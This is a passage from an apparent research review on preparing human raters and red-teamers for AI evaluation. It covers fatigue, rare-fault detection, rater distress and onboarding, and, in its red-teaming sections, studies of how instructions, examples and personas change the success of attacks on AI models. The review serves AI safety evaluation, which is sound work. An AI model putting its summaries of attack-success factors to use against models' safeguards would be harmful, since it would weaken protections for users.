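Ana's flags can still be useful even if only 14% of them are correct, because a second rater would have to recheck only 575 answers instead of 10,000. But overall accuracy is a bad way to score this job. In her usual state, Ana makes 515 errors (20 missed faults and 495 false alarms). With the higher threshold, she makes only about 160 because she flags far fewer sound answers, but she misses 40 faults. Someone who never flagged anything would make 100 errors and be 99% accurate. A project that pays for overall accuracy therefore rewards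 raters for missing faults, and should track hits and false alarms separately.

### Long sessions

The best test of time on task comes from language examinations. In *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters*, Ling, Mollaun and Xi (2014) compared 72 raters under four working patterns that differed in shift length and in how long raters worked on one task without stopping. The raters scored about 14,000 recorded answers from the TOEFL speaking test. A "true" score already existed for 5,446 of these answers, so the researchers could measure accuracy as well as agreement.

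Accuracy was high overall in this study, but raters with shorter shifts or sessions were on average more accurate, consistent and productive. The most accurate and consistent group worked six hours, split into three two-hour sessions. The comparison doesn't show whether tired raters became more lenient, more severe or more erratic, which a project would need to know before trying to correct their scores.

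Raters' accuracy shows little sign of a general decline over days and weeks. In *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts*, Palermo (2022) used records from a US school examination programme in which 1,329 raters scored short written answers from 0 to 2. About 5% of the answers already had an expert score, and the raters couldn't tell which. Across 644,670 ratings of these answers, raters differed from the expert score by an average of 0.15 points. The group's average accuracy didn't rise or fall over time, but individual raters' accuracy varied significantly from day to day.

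Raters on the evening shift were slightly less accurate than those on the day shift. Fatigue may be the cause, but evening work may also attract different people, perhaps those coming from another job. Palermo measured time in days, so its trend would not show whether a rater's accuracy fell every afternoon and recovered by morning.

There is much less evidence from AI labeling. In the conclusion of *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data*, Henley and Piorkowski (2024) write that annotators began to show signs of fatigue after an hour. But their study compared labeling tools, and they measured cognitive load, usability and the number of labels, not fatigue or accuracy. The remark is therefore too little evidence to justify a one-hour limit. Ten employees of a technology company labeled chatbot conversations for 25 minutes in a spreadsheet and 25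 minutes in a new tool, within a session of about 75 minutes. All ten completed more labels in the second block than in the first, probably because they had learned the task.

Mortágua (2025), in *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, reports fewer labeling errors when a program considers annotators' mood and fatigue when assigning labeling tasks. But Mortágua simulated the annotators and assumed that fatigue worsens their performance by 2% or 4%, so the study can show how a project might use such a figure but doesn't test whether it is right.

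### Missing what rarely appears

People searching for a target are more likely to miss it when it is rare. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, describe the experiment by Wolfe and others that made this problem well known. People missed the target 7% of the time when it appeared in 50% of the displays, and 30% of the time when it appeared in 1%.

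Older research on vigilance found something similar among people watching for brief signals. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that screening differs because an X-ray stays in view until the radiologist moves on. Rating is closer to screening, because the mould answer doesn't disappear while Ana is looking away.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition with targets in 40–60% of displays to one with targets in 1–30%. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting a target rose by an average of 1.80 standard deviations, a very large effect, while their sensitivity did not change significantly. The 1.80 may be too high, because larger studies found smaller shifts and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data, but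 the direction of the shift was very consistent.

The shift can happen because people demand more evidence before they call something a target, or because they stop looking sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes both: when threats are rare, screeners look at fewer objects in each bag and decide sooner that it contains no threat. Ana would be demanding more evidence if she noticed the bleach in step 6 but decided it was probably fine, and she would be stopping sooner if she quit reading at step 4 because the last 200 numbered lists had been harmless. Unlike long sessions, rare faults make people faster, so a rater who speeds up may not be getting better at the job.

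Detection seems to depend on the rate of each particular fault, as well as the overall rate. Mitroff and Biggs (2013), in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, analysed millions of searches from an airport-security phone game and found that players were very poor at detecting the rarest items. If 10% of answers have some fault, Ana will stay alert to faults in general, but she may still miss a dangerous combination of steps that turns up once in 5,000 answers.

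All this research used pictures, and reading an argument is quite different from looking for a knife in a suitcase. The tendency to stop early probably carries over to reading, since raters already skip words near the end of answers they are about to reject, but no one knows whether the effect is the same size.

### Widening the category

Rarity can also have the opposite effect, leading people to widen a category. Levari and others showed people dots ranging from mostly blue to mostly purple, and asked which colour each one was. *When experience does not promote expertise* describes how people began to call some of the purple dots blue when blue dots became rare. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* reports the same pattern in judgements of what counts as a mental illness, though the effects were small.

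Feedback seems to determine whether the threshold rises or falls. Caruso and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which people who learned after each decision whether they had been right became more reluctant to report a rare category, while people without feedback became more willing to report it. In the meta-analysis, feedback after every item made the rise in threshold larger by 0.97. People who are constantly told that there was nothing there probably learn not to expect anything. Without feedback, people who keep answering "no" may suspect that they are missing something.

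Raters seldom learn whether a particular judgement was right, and the evidence is mixed on whether this leads them to widen the category. If it does, Ana might start to treat a forgotten window as a major fault after weeks of harmless cleaning tips. In several visual search tasks without feedback, the threshold didn't show its usual rise, but it didn't reliably fall either. In one of these tasks, both novices and experts looked for cancerous blood cells (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025, *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*).

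*Hip fracture or not?* found that experts were more willing to report a fracture when fractures were common, as one would expect, but novices were more willing when fractures were rare. Neither group's sensitivity depended on how common fractures were. If raters behave like this, a change in how common faults are could make a new recruit more willing to report them and a veteran less willing, or the reverse. Their agreement would then fall even though neither had become worse at spotting faults.

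### Strain from distressing material

Some prompts concern self-harm, abuse or violence, and little is known about how reading them for hours affects a rater's judgement. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that distressed raters may come to prefer answers that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional validation over answers that move on to practical help. This would be a change in what raters prefer rather than in their ability to notice faults or their threshold for flagging them.

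They make a mathematical argument for taking this seriously. Let p₀ be the probability that an unstrained rater prefers a given answer, f the share of labels that come from strained raters, and δ the amount strain changes that probability. The average preference in the data is then p₀ + fδ. If strain affects 20% of labels and raises the probability by 15 percentage points, an answer that would have won half its comparisons wins 53%. Collecting more labels under the same conditions doesn't remove the extra three points, just as it doesn't remove any other mistake that raters share.

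Shared working conditions would also make the bias harder to measure. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that if 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and labels within a group have a correlation of 0.1, their data are only as informative as data from about 48 independent raters.

These values are all illustrative. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators and safety labelers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that direct evidence from preference ranking "remains limited", and they report no measurements of raters' accuracy or speed.

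A proposed audit would give a model 200 prompts, some about grief, abuse or loneliness and some neutral, and measure how much validation its answers contain and how early it appears. A model that is unusually validating only on the distressing prompts would fit the hypothesis, but its developer might have trained it to behave that way on purpose. A more direct test would check whether the same rater's choices drift as distressing prompts accumulate during a session, but this requires records that developers keep private. If the drift remains after allowing for topic and changes to the rubric, strain becomes a much more likely explanation.

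### Which remedies have been tested

Of the usual remedies for fatigue, shorter sessions have the best evidence from studies of professional scorers and people doing similar work. The TOEFL comparison supports two-hour sessions over longer ones. It doesn't show whether one hour would be better still, or whether raters benefited from the rest between sessions or from a change of task.

Rest alone may do little for rare faults, since people miss them even in short experiments. Researchers have tried many other remedies, mostly without success. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) report in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that making people wait before answering did not help, nor did showing them which parts of the picture they hadn't looked at. Filming people improved their detection overall but did not reduce the effect of rarity. Having two people check each picture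 helped in one study but not in another.

Inserting known targets works better. Becker and colleagues had students look for a T among Ls when only 10% of displays contained one. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that each contained a T, and pointed out the T after each answer, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed very rare.

In another of their experiments, 81 students looked for either a T or an O. One letter appeared in 80% of the inserted displays and the other in 20%. Students' hit rate rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for the common letter and from 66.9% to 69.9% for the other, though the smaller rise could be chance. In a third experiment, the insertions did not help people find a letter that never appeared in them. Eye tracking suggested that this was because people looked first at shapes that resembled the letter they had seen most.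 So if a project inserts only answers with dangerous cleaning advice, raters may get no better at noticing medicines that interact.

Students also improved when nobody told them which displays were insertions, which suggests that the main benefit comes from making targets seem more common. Becker and colleagues still recommend giving feedback on the insertions, because otherwise people miss some of them. This is compatible with the meta-analysis, since feedback on every item reminds people how rare targets are, while feedback on inserted targets makes them seem more common.

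Airports in many countries already project fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection improved at airports that adopted the system, compared with those that had not. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting known cancers did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that in earlier experiments by Wolfe and others, bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised false alarms as well as hits. False alarms may have stayed low in the letter experiments because few people mistake an L for a T, whereas faults in AI answers are much more ambiguous.

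Many projects already hide items with known answers in the queue to measure accuracy, as the school examination programme did. Including faulty answers among them could also make faults less rare for the rater. If 5% of Ana's queue consists of inserted faulty answers and 1% of the rest is faulty, about 6% of what she sees has a fault. The project pays for the time she spends on the inserted answers, but it also gets a running estimate of her hit rate. To estimate her false-alarm rate, it would need to include answers known to be sound as well.

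Pay may also help raters find rare failures. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, 2023) found that people were faster and more accurate on rare targets when rewards differed between targets than when they were equal, though rarity still had a stronger influence than reward. Kunar and colleagues reduced the effect of rarity with false feedback that exaggerated how much people had missed, but in a mammogram task this made people flag too much. Lying to raters about their work also seems bad for retention.

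Rotating raters between tasks is common advice, but none of these studies isolates its effect on their accuracy. Rotation could even do harm when some of the material is distressing. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that people who move between safety labeling and preference ranking may carry the strain from one task to the other. A project that rotates its raters should therefore check whether their preferences change both during and after a shift on distressing prompts.

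### What training can change

Training can improve sensitivity. In the four experiments in *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training*, novices learned to recognise 14 kinds of harmless object and became better at finding threats in simulated baggage. Similar training might teach raters what ordinary, safe cleaning advice looks like, so that they notice an odd step.

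But a skilled rater can still get tired or stop expecting faults. The meta-analysis found no reliable difference between novices and professionals in how much rarity shifted their thresholds, and *When experience does not promote expertise* reports that security professionals missed fake IDs when they were rare. In the formula that describes Ana and Ben, training raises skill (p), while fatigue probably lowers attention (η). A course might help indirectly, since familiar rules take up less working memory, which may make the work less tiring, but nobody has shown that this is enough to replace a break.

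Training can also move the threshold by accident. A course needs plenty of faulty answers, because a trainee who practised on realistic material would see only about one fault per hundred items. But people adjust their threshold to how often they see faults. Schneier (2010), in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, quotes an experiment with simulated baggage in which false alarms went up when 98% of the bags contained a target. The adjustment can persist after the practice ends. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, found such persistent effects in a large online study of skin lesions.

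Suppose a fault-rich course leaves Ana with the lower threshold in the table. Of 10,000 real answers, she would flag 89 of the 100 faulty ones and about 1,090 sound ones. She would catch nine more faults than usual but raise almost 600 more false alarms, and only about 8% of her flags would be right. The lower threshold may be worthwhile if a missed fault could poison someone and a colleague rechecks every flag, but probably not if each flag automatically blocks an answer.

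Becker and colleagues began their experiments with 40 or 50 practice displays, without feedback, in which targets appeared as often as in the real task, so that people's thresholds would suit it. A course could likewise end with a stretch of mostly sound answers. Telling trainees that only 1% of answers are faulty would be quicker, but it could make them miss more faults, since expecting few targets is part of what raises the threshold.

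## Instructing red-teamers: reviews, simulations and user studies

Most of the training in earlier sections tries to bring people to the same verdict, so it has worked if five trainees all give the mould answer a 1 for safety. Red-teamers are more useful when they find different faults, because a developer who pays five people to test the shop's chatbot learns of only one fault if they all report the same one.

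Suppose a chatbot has 20 faults, all equally easy to find, and five red-teamers each find four. If they search independently, they can expect to find about 13 different faults in total (20 × (1 − 0.8⁵)). Suppose a course then shows them all the same example, and afterwards they each find the same six faults. The team now finds fewer than half as many faults as before, even though each member finds 50% more.

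Red-teamers should still agree on whether a response is harmful, since that part of the job is a form of grading. Showing trainees how an expert judged a report probably won't narrow their search, but showing them how the expert found the fault might.

### Design fixation

People often use examples to stimulate new ideas, but *Exposure effects in design idea generation* explains that experiments have found designers can become fixated on them. *Overcoming design fixation through education and creativity methods* (Howard et al., 2013) credits Jansson and Smith (1991) with drawing attention to the problem. Jansson and Smith asked designers to solve problems such as how to carry a bicycle on a car, and showed some of them a picture of an existing solution. Those designers tended to repeat its features, including some that the researchers had chosen because they contradicted the brief. Telling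 people to avoid those features didn't stop them, and experienced designers were susceptible too.

*To copy or not to copy* reports that other researchers have also found that people copy flawed examples. Warnings against this have had mixed results. The crowd workers in Parmar and colleagues' study seem to have done much the same thing when they copied phrases from their instructions.

Examples can also help. *Fixation or inspiration?* (Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2015) combined 43 design studies. People who saw examples produced ideas in fewer categories, and more of their ideas resembled the examples. But their ideas were also more novel, and those who copied more tended to produce better ideas. The gains in novelty and quality were larger when people saw fewer and less common examples. The paper suggests that a single unusual example may lead people to search one remote part of a problem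 deeply instead of moving between different parts.

For red-teaming, this suggests giving each person just one unusual example, different from everyone else's. The team might then search deeply in several places. This is a guess based on studies of product design, which measured the quality of ideas rather than the number of separate faults a team found.

Withholding examples doesn't guarantee variety either. The University of Michigan's *When stuck in a rut, it may be time to try ideas from others* (2020) describes a study in which new engineers who saw no example tended to stick to their own first idea. This is less of a problem for a team than for someone working alone, because five people stuck on different ideas still cover more ground than five stuck on the same one. The timing, form and specificity of examples also matter, according to *Generative AI as a cognitive support tool in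 early-stage design ideation*. A project could therefore let red-teamers try their own ideas before showing them anyone else's.

Unlike someone sketching a bicycle rack, a red-teamer sees how the model responds. This feedback gives red-teamers a reason to drop ideas that keep failing and reuse ones that work, so it could reduce fixation on a bad example but strengthen fixation on a good one.

### How instructions differ

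The wording of a red team's instructions may also affect what the team finds. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, of which only 38 used human red-teamers and the other 190 used AI.

They found thirteen ways in which instructions differ. Five concern the text itself:

- how narrowly it names the risk
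- how long it is
- whether it has examples
- whether it defines the harm
- what it forbids

The other eight concern the exercise around it: the expertise participants need, the system they attack, how they access it, whether they also judge the results, how the organisers define success, the format of reports, the limits on time or attempts, whether participants work at the same time, and what they receive for taking part. Exercises with human participants lasted from 30 minutes to two weeks, and payments ranged from $38 for a short session to $2,000 for ten hours of work by cybersecurity professionals.

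Instructions for human red-teamers usually begin with the goal. Many suggest topics or strategies, and some set rules about what participants must not do. Some give detailed examples that contrast a valid finding with an invalid one, which teaches people how to judge whether a finding is valid. The examples in instructions for AI agents are more often complete attacks for the agent to imitate. Evidence about one kind of example may therefore be only weak evidence about the other.

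The review covers only what organisers published. Some withheld their instructions to prevent misuse, and others mentioned red-teaming without saying what they had told participants. People at live events may also have asked questions that no report records.

### A simulation with 45 sets of instructions

Feffer and colleagues then tested whether instructions affect results. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises with people, one each from Anthropic, Meta, KAIST (a South Korean university), Gray Swan (an AI security company) and AISI.

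| Source of text | Words | Examples | Definition of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 169 | Yes | No |
| Meta | 138 | No | Yes |
| KAIST | 73 | No | No |
| Gray Swan | 159 | No | No |
| AISI | 373 | Yes | Yes |

An AI model rewrote each text for three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, their bodies or property, and their mental health) and at three levels of detail, naming the general kind of harm, a narrower kind, or a specific harm within the narrower kind. This produced 45 sets of instructions. The same model wrote 100 attempts from each set, which the researchers refined with an automatic method and ran against five AI models, for a total of 22,500 attempts. They then removed those in which a model had failed to respond properly, leaving 20,812. Another AI model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each response from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

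| Property of the instructions | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Examples: with / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| Definition of harm: with / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |
| Length: short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Harm named: general / narrower / specific | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |

Instructions with examples did about 50% better than those without. Instructions that defined the harm did worse than those that didn't, and medium-length ones did worse than short or long ones. All four properties were statistically significant in a model that controlled for the kind of harm, the source text and the target, though the result for definitions was close to the threshold (p = 0.042). Length was by far the strongest predictor. Short instructions did better than long ones in that model, although long ones did better in the raw figures.

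These results don't justify adding examples and deleting definitions. The researchers deliberately varied the kind of harm and the level of detail, but not whether a text had examples. They compared two texts that happened to have examples with three that didn't. The comparison for definitions has the same weakness, and so does much of the comparison for length, because the source texts ranged from 73 to 373 words.

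The AISI text had both examples and definitions, so it counts towards both averages, and the gap between 21.7% and 15.1% must come from the difference between the Anthropic and Meta texts. If each text contributed about equally many valid attempts, the Anthropic version succeeded about 13 percentage points more often than the Meta version. But the two texts also differ in other ways that could have produced some of the gap. For instance, Anthropic's encourages participants to be creative, while Meta's limits messages to 30 words.

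More attempts would not solve this problem, because the 20,812 attempts still come from only five texts. Feffer and colleagues repeated the simulation with a more capable, proprietary model, first as the target and then as the attacker, and found the same patterns, so the results are less likely to be a quirk of one attacker. But the repeats started from the same five texts, so they can't separate the effect of the examples from that of the rest of the text.

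The evidence on how specifically to name the harm is stronger, because the researchers controlled this variable, but it gives no general rule. When instructions named a specific harm instead of a general kind, the success rate fell from 19.2% to 15.3% for harm to autonomy and from 14.6% to 12.5% for physical harm. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% with the general kind to 16.0% with a narrower kind, then rose to 22.7% with a specific harm. Naming a target may help attackers focus, or it may lead them to a narrow area that the developer has guarded well.

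### From AI agents to people

The simulation involved no people, and Feffer and colleagues stress that simulations can't replace studies with people. Their explanations also give some reason to expect people to react differently. They suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to imitate, while a definition may trigger safety refusals, which human red-teamers haven't been trained to make. A definition could also help people recognise a fault, but the simulated attacker didn't need this help because a separate AI model judged success.

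The result for examples seems more likely to carry over to people, since they imitate examples too, but this imitation worries researchers who study fixation. The simulation measured the share of attempts that succeeded, not how many different faults they exposed, so an attacker that repeated one successful idea 100 times would have scored 100%. The measure also counts mild and severe harms equally.

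The simulation is more convincing as a warning about how to read results. In the statistical model, changing the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as changing the target model (1.31). If red-teamers report few privacy faults, the chatbot may protect privacy well, or the instructions may not have covered it. Feffer and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the instructions, or at least their main properties, with the results.

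### Personas, success and variety

*PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) measured success and variety separately. It added personas, which are short descriptions of imaginary people, to an existing automatic method and tested the combination on six AI models. An AI model rewrote test prompts from each persona's point of view. Some personas were red-teaming experts and others were ordinary users. The researchers either wrote a persona themselves and kept it throughout, or had an AI model generate new ones to suit each prompt.

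| Personas | Success rate | Variety score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.153 | 0.592 |
| One fixed expert | 0.257 | 0.580 |
| Another fixed expert | 0.21 | 0.553 |
| One fixed ordinary user | 0.143 | 0.565 |
| Another fixed ordinary user | 0.133 | 0.633 |
| Generated experts | 0.223 | 0.632 |
| Generated ordinary users | 0.160 | 0.670 |

The fixed expert persona had the highest success rate but produced less varied prompts than using no persona. A developer who chose it for its success rate alone might find the same fault many times over. Generated ordinary-user personas produced the most varied prompts but succeeded hardly more often than the original method. Generated expert personas did well on both success rate and variety.

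The variety score is a rough measure because it depends on how few words the prompts share, and two prompts with no words in common can expose the same fault. For human red-teamers, a better measure would be the number of distinct faults found, although deciding which faults are duplicates takes careful judgement.

### Eleven practitioners with an AI assistant

Deng and colleagues also built an interactive version and tried it with 11 people who evaluate and red-team AI systems for a living. The participants spent about ten minutes working by hand, ten with a tool that offered ready-made categories of risk and style, and thirty with the persona tool. In the last session they wrote personas and edited the prompts the tool produced, and they could ask for suggestions.

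All 11 participants were surprised by what the tool produced from their own personas, and said they would not have thought of those directions. Several found the suggestions most useful for breaking out of a repetitive pattern, even when they didn't follow them. This is some evidence that suggestions can counteract fixation, but it relies on self-reports. The researchers did not compare how many different faults people found with and without the tool.

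Participants who edited the prompts more had more successes (r = 0.79), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (r = −0.68). The participant who wrote the most personas made only three further edits and had no successes. Another wrote four personas, made nine edits and had four successes. Deng and colleagues conclude that refining a prompt seems more productive than writing another persona.

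That may be good advice, but the evidence for it is weak. With 11 people, the true correlation for editing could plausibly be between 0.35 and 0.94. Everyone had the same half hour, so time spent on personas left less time for editing. People may also have edited more because an attempt was going well, or written new personas because nothing was working. The count of successes again leaves out variety. Someone who tries many starting points may succeed less often but find a fault nobody else would have.

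The study also can't show that personas work better than the other two methods, because everyone used personas last, after practising for twenty minutes and seeing the ready-made categories. The researchers acknowledge this and call for a controlled experiment with a larger sample.

### Twenty novices with hint cards

*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller picture of how beginners learn. The researchers recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, a group commonly stereotyped as less able, and asked them to get AI models to express that stereotype. The short text they received is the KAIST text used in the simulation.

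Participants first had 20 minutes of training on bias in AI, the purpose of red-teaming, how to record their work and how to judge whether a response was harmful. They also got optional hint cards describing six general strategies. The researchers took the cards' examples from unrelated topics to avoid pushing participants towards particular approaches.

In 45 minutes, the 20 participants made 82 attempts, of which they judged 52 successful, 16 failed and 14 ambiguous. Most kept the cards open throughout. Most people struggled at first and did markedly better after their first success. They then tended to reuse whatever had worked and change the details. One participant used the same strategy in five of eight attempts.

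Participants said the cards helped them develop an intuition for the task, but they wanted examples about the stereotype itself, or successful attempts by other participants. Cognitive load theory would support their request, since a novice has to work out how an unrelated example applies. Research on fixation supports the researchers' choice of unrelated examples, because a closer example would be easier to copy. A project could try to get both benefits by letting people explore on their own first, then showing them each other's results halfway through. If expertise reversal applies to red-teamers, they might instead put the cards away after their first success.

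The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the training or the cards made any difference. One participant ignored the cards and looked up academic research instead.

The 14 ambiguous attempts suggest that these novices also needed help judging responses. Some responses were partly harmful and partly safe. Others presented discrimination as a plain fact, and participants found it hard to separate their own discomfort from the criteria. Some participants called such responses safe in order to be objective. An expert's verdict on a few borderline responses, with reasons, might have helped without giving anyone an idea to copy.

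### Novices and experts

Many red-teamers are fairly new to the work. In interviews with 17 people in or close to red-teaming in China, *Organization Matters* (2025) found that more than half had under a year's experience, and the most experienced had four years. The sample came from social networks and personal referrals, so it may not represent the profession.

A red-teamer can be an expert in the method, the subject or both. The 20 novices knew little about red-teaming but a lot about the stereotype, and many drew on their own experiences. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which medical professionals found clinical risks that technical teams had overlooked. In another study they cite, people from a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. Both findings suggest that subject experts notice different things, but not that they need less training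 in method.

We can't use the novices' 63% success rate to compare them with the 11 practitioners, because the two groups attacked different models and looked for different harms. The novices also judged their own results.

No published trial seems to have randomly assigned red-teamers to different training, or to instructions with and without examples. None seems to have compared how novices and experts respond to the same course. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 exercises and methods and also found little earlier work on how instructions affect people who probe AI systems.

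### Preparing for distressing material

Red-teaming can be upsetting even in a short session. Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate their distress from 0 to 100 before and after the task. The average rise was 1.08 times the standard deviation of the individual changes. If those changes were normally distributed, about six people in seven would have become more distressed. Negative feelings increased by a similar amount, and participants came to believe that others saw their group less favorably. Their individual self-esteem and positive feelings did not change significantly. The researchers recommended follow-up support for five of the 20 participants because of their reactions.

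These figures may be too high for red-teamers in general, because the participants were trying to get a model to insult people like themselves. They may also be too low, because the researchers screened out seven applicants with signs of trauma. The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell how much of the distress came from the model's responses rather than from thinking about discrimination for 45 minutes.

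Some participants felt both proud and hurt when a model produced what they were looking for, and some were comforted when it refused. These feelings could also affect the work, since a red-teamer who dreads succeeding may stop too early.

The usual preparation is a warning. *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings, Content Warnings, and Content Notes* (Bridgland and colleagues, 2023) combined the experiments on warnings and found that warnings did not reduce distress. The average effect on people's emotional response was close to zero (d = 0.02), according to Life in Mind's summary. Warnings did make people more anxious beforehand. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Caution*, the finding on distress is based on nine studies and the finding on anxiety on five.

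The experiments did not study people who produce disturbing material for hours for work, but they give no reason to think a warning would protect a red-teamer. A warning is still necessary for consent. Kim and colleagues mentioned the risk in their recruitment notice, so people could decide not to apply. They also let participants stop at any time with full pay.

Perhaps warnings don't help because they describe the distress people may feel without explaining how to reduce it. Medical Xpress (2023) reports Bridgland's suggestion that training in regulating emotions could make warnings more useful. The meta-analysis did not test this.

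In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) look to other professions for more active methods. They point out that red-teamers, unlike content moderators, help create the material they find disturbing, often while playing someone malicious. Knowing that the other party is a machine may not prevent the stress. In an experiment they cite, people who gave pretend electric shocks to a virtual character showed physical signs of stress even though they knew she wasn't real. The signs were weaker, but still present, when participants communicated with her only by text.

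Actors who play disturbing characters use "de-roling", a routine for separating themselves from the part, and talk about the experience with colleagues afterwards. Pendse and colleagues suggest that red-teamers could do the same, for instance by using a separate computer profile for the work and discussing how it felt as well as what they found. They suggest that red-teamers could also prepare like journalists who handle violent images, by talking to someone who has seen similar material, imagining how they themselves would cope, and writing down their own early signs of stress. They also suggest giving each person a variety of projects, as some social work agencies do with cases.

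These proposals are plausible and most would take few resources, but they don't come from trials with red-teamers. The 20 novices did a five-minute breathing exercise after the task, but they rated their distress only before the exercise, so the study can't show whether it helped.

Some practitioners distanced themselves from harmful content by writing a persona as someone else. Deng and colleagues noticed that people were more reluctant to pursue such content when they wrote the persona as "I". One said that "I" felt too close and that they "kept pulling back". Writing in the third person might therefore protect red-teamers and let them test a model more thoroughly. But the researchers did not measure distress, and they warn that an invented character may lead people away from what real users experience, and that experience was the reason for recruiting the novices in Korea.

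## An onboarding programme assembled from the evidence

AI projects sometimes describe in an appendix how they prepared their raters, and those that do are probably the more careful ones. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to extract details of 2,667 labelling tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology. The papers frequently reported how researchers had recruited labellers, but often not whether anyone had trained them.

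*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) distinguishes training from qualification tests and from filters, such as a minimum number of completed tasks. Projects often combine all three, which makes it hard to tell what the training contributed.

### Selecting people or teaching them

For *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (2025), Kaskov, Petrova and colleagues needed people to label AI-generated images that might show two meanings of one word, such as a palm tree and the palm of a hand.

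| Stage | Workers |
|---|---|
| Began training (5 tasks) | 7,765 |
| Got at least 3 tasks right and went on to the exam | 6,477 |
| Finished the 21-item exam | 5,297 |
| Got at least 18 items right | 1,138 |

Only 15% of those who started qualified. Kaskov and colleagues write that the training was meant to screen people for their ability to understand the instructions and use the interface. The 1,138 may have learned something from it, but we can't tell from these figures.

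Selection can raise average accuracy even if nobody learns anything. Suppose half the recruits are 70% accurate and half are 90% accurate, so the average is 80%. If recruits must get at least eight out of ten items right to pass, the average among those who pass is about 84%.

*Exploring Effectiveness of Inter-Microtask Qualification Tests in Crowdsourcing* (Morinaga, Saito and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect of tests without training. Workers labelled pictures of cattle from farm cameras, and the researchers combined three workers' labels for each picture. On a hard task, the combined labels were 64.5% accurate without a test and 76.1% when workers had passed a test on that task. On an easy task, accuracy was 91.3% without a test, 93.2% when workers had passed the easy task's test and 96.4% when they had passed the hard task's test. Morinaga and colleagues suggest that tests may partly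 measure how diligently people answer. If so, a test could keep out inattentive raters like Ben. But each tested group had only 16 to 26 people, so a few careful workers could account for much of the difference.

Some projects select and train workers at the same time. *Cicero* (2018), which built a system in which crowd workers argue about their answers, found that people worked inconsistently after minimal training. It switched to a quiz that introduced the relevant concepts with each question and gave feedback on each answer. *XToM* (2025) used a 20-item pilot both to check annotators' reliability and to correct their typical errors. Combining selection and training is efficient, but someone with a high final score may already have been good before the training.

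*Controlled Text Reduction* (2022) selected workers in open rounds, then trained them in separate paid rounds, with a 20-minute video and a review of their work after each round. Of the 15 who began training, 11 completed it. Feedback doesn't help everyone, though. *POQue* (2022), a dataset about events in stories, discarded the work of 26 people. Its researchers judged that ten had acted in bad faith, but the other 16 seemed to be trying and still did not follow the instructions after repeated feedback.

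Checks can continue after onboarding. In *Help Me Write a Story*, Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025) had 64 people judge AI feedback on short stories, after a tutorial and a quiz on three stories. After every batch, the researchers checked how closely each person agreed with others and how long they spent per story, and graded by hand the work of anyone whose results were unusual. They had other people redo about 360 responses, or 6% of the total. A quiz on three stories can't measure much, so the later checks probably did more to protect the data.

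High agreement after training doesn't show that the training worked. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), five raters had the same training before they judged chatbots' replies to simulated users in distress, some of whom had delusions. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.77 to 0.88 on safety questions, but only 0.27 to 0.49 on empathy questions.

### Six stages for a grader

Suppose Ana is learning to grade single answers against a rubric. The programme below combines the methods that have the best evidence. Nobody has tested the whole sequence, and the numbers of items are guesses.

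| Stage | What Ana does | Where the evidence comes from | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Placement test | Says what decides the score of six answers, with a minute for each | Algebra lessons | Borrowed from another field |
| 2. Worked judgements | Studies two, with reasons | Algebra lessons, web searches by paid workers | Borrowed from another field |
| 3. Flawed judgement | Finds and corrects another rater's mistake | Mathematics lessons | Borrowed from another field |
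| 4. Partly completed judgements | Does more of the steps herself each time | Physics, probability and circuit problems | Borrowed from another field |
| 5. Independent grading | Grades at least 20 answers and sees the expert's score and reasons after each | Staff appraisal, medical examinations, one study of AI-written text | Borrowed, and tested on a related AI task with little gain |
| 6. Spaced rechecks | Grades 20 hidden items after a week and 20 more after a month | What is known about forgetting | Inferred from theory |

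A **placement test** decides where each person starts. If Ana names the decisive fault and the relevant rule for at least five of the six answers, she can go straight to independent grading. The answers should be short, because an AI answer can take more than a minute to read. In algebra lessons, a program used similar quick tests to help decide how much support to give each student. *ORCA* (2026), a benchmark for translating data-science code, also gave a quiz before any teaching, but only those who passed could continue.

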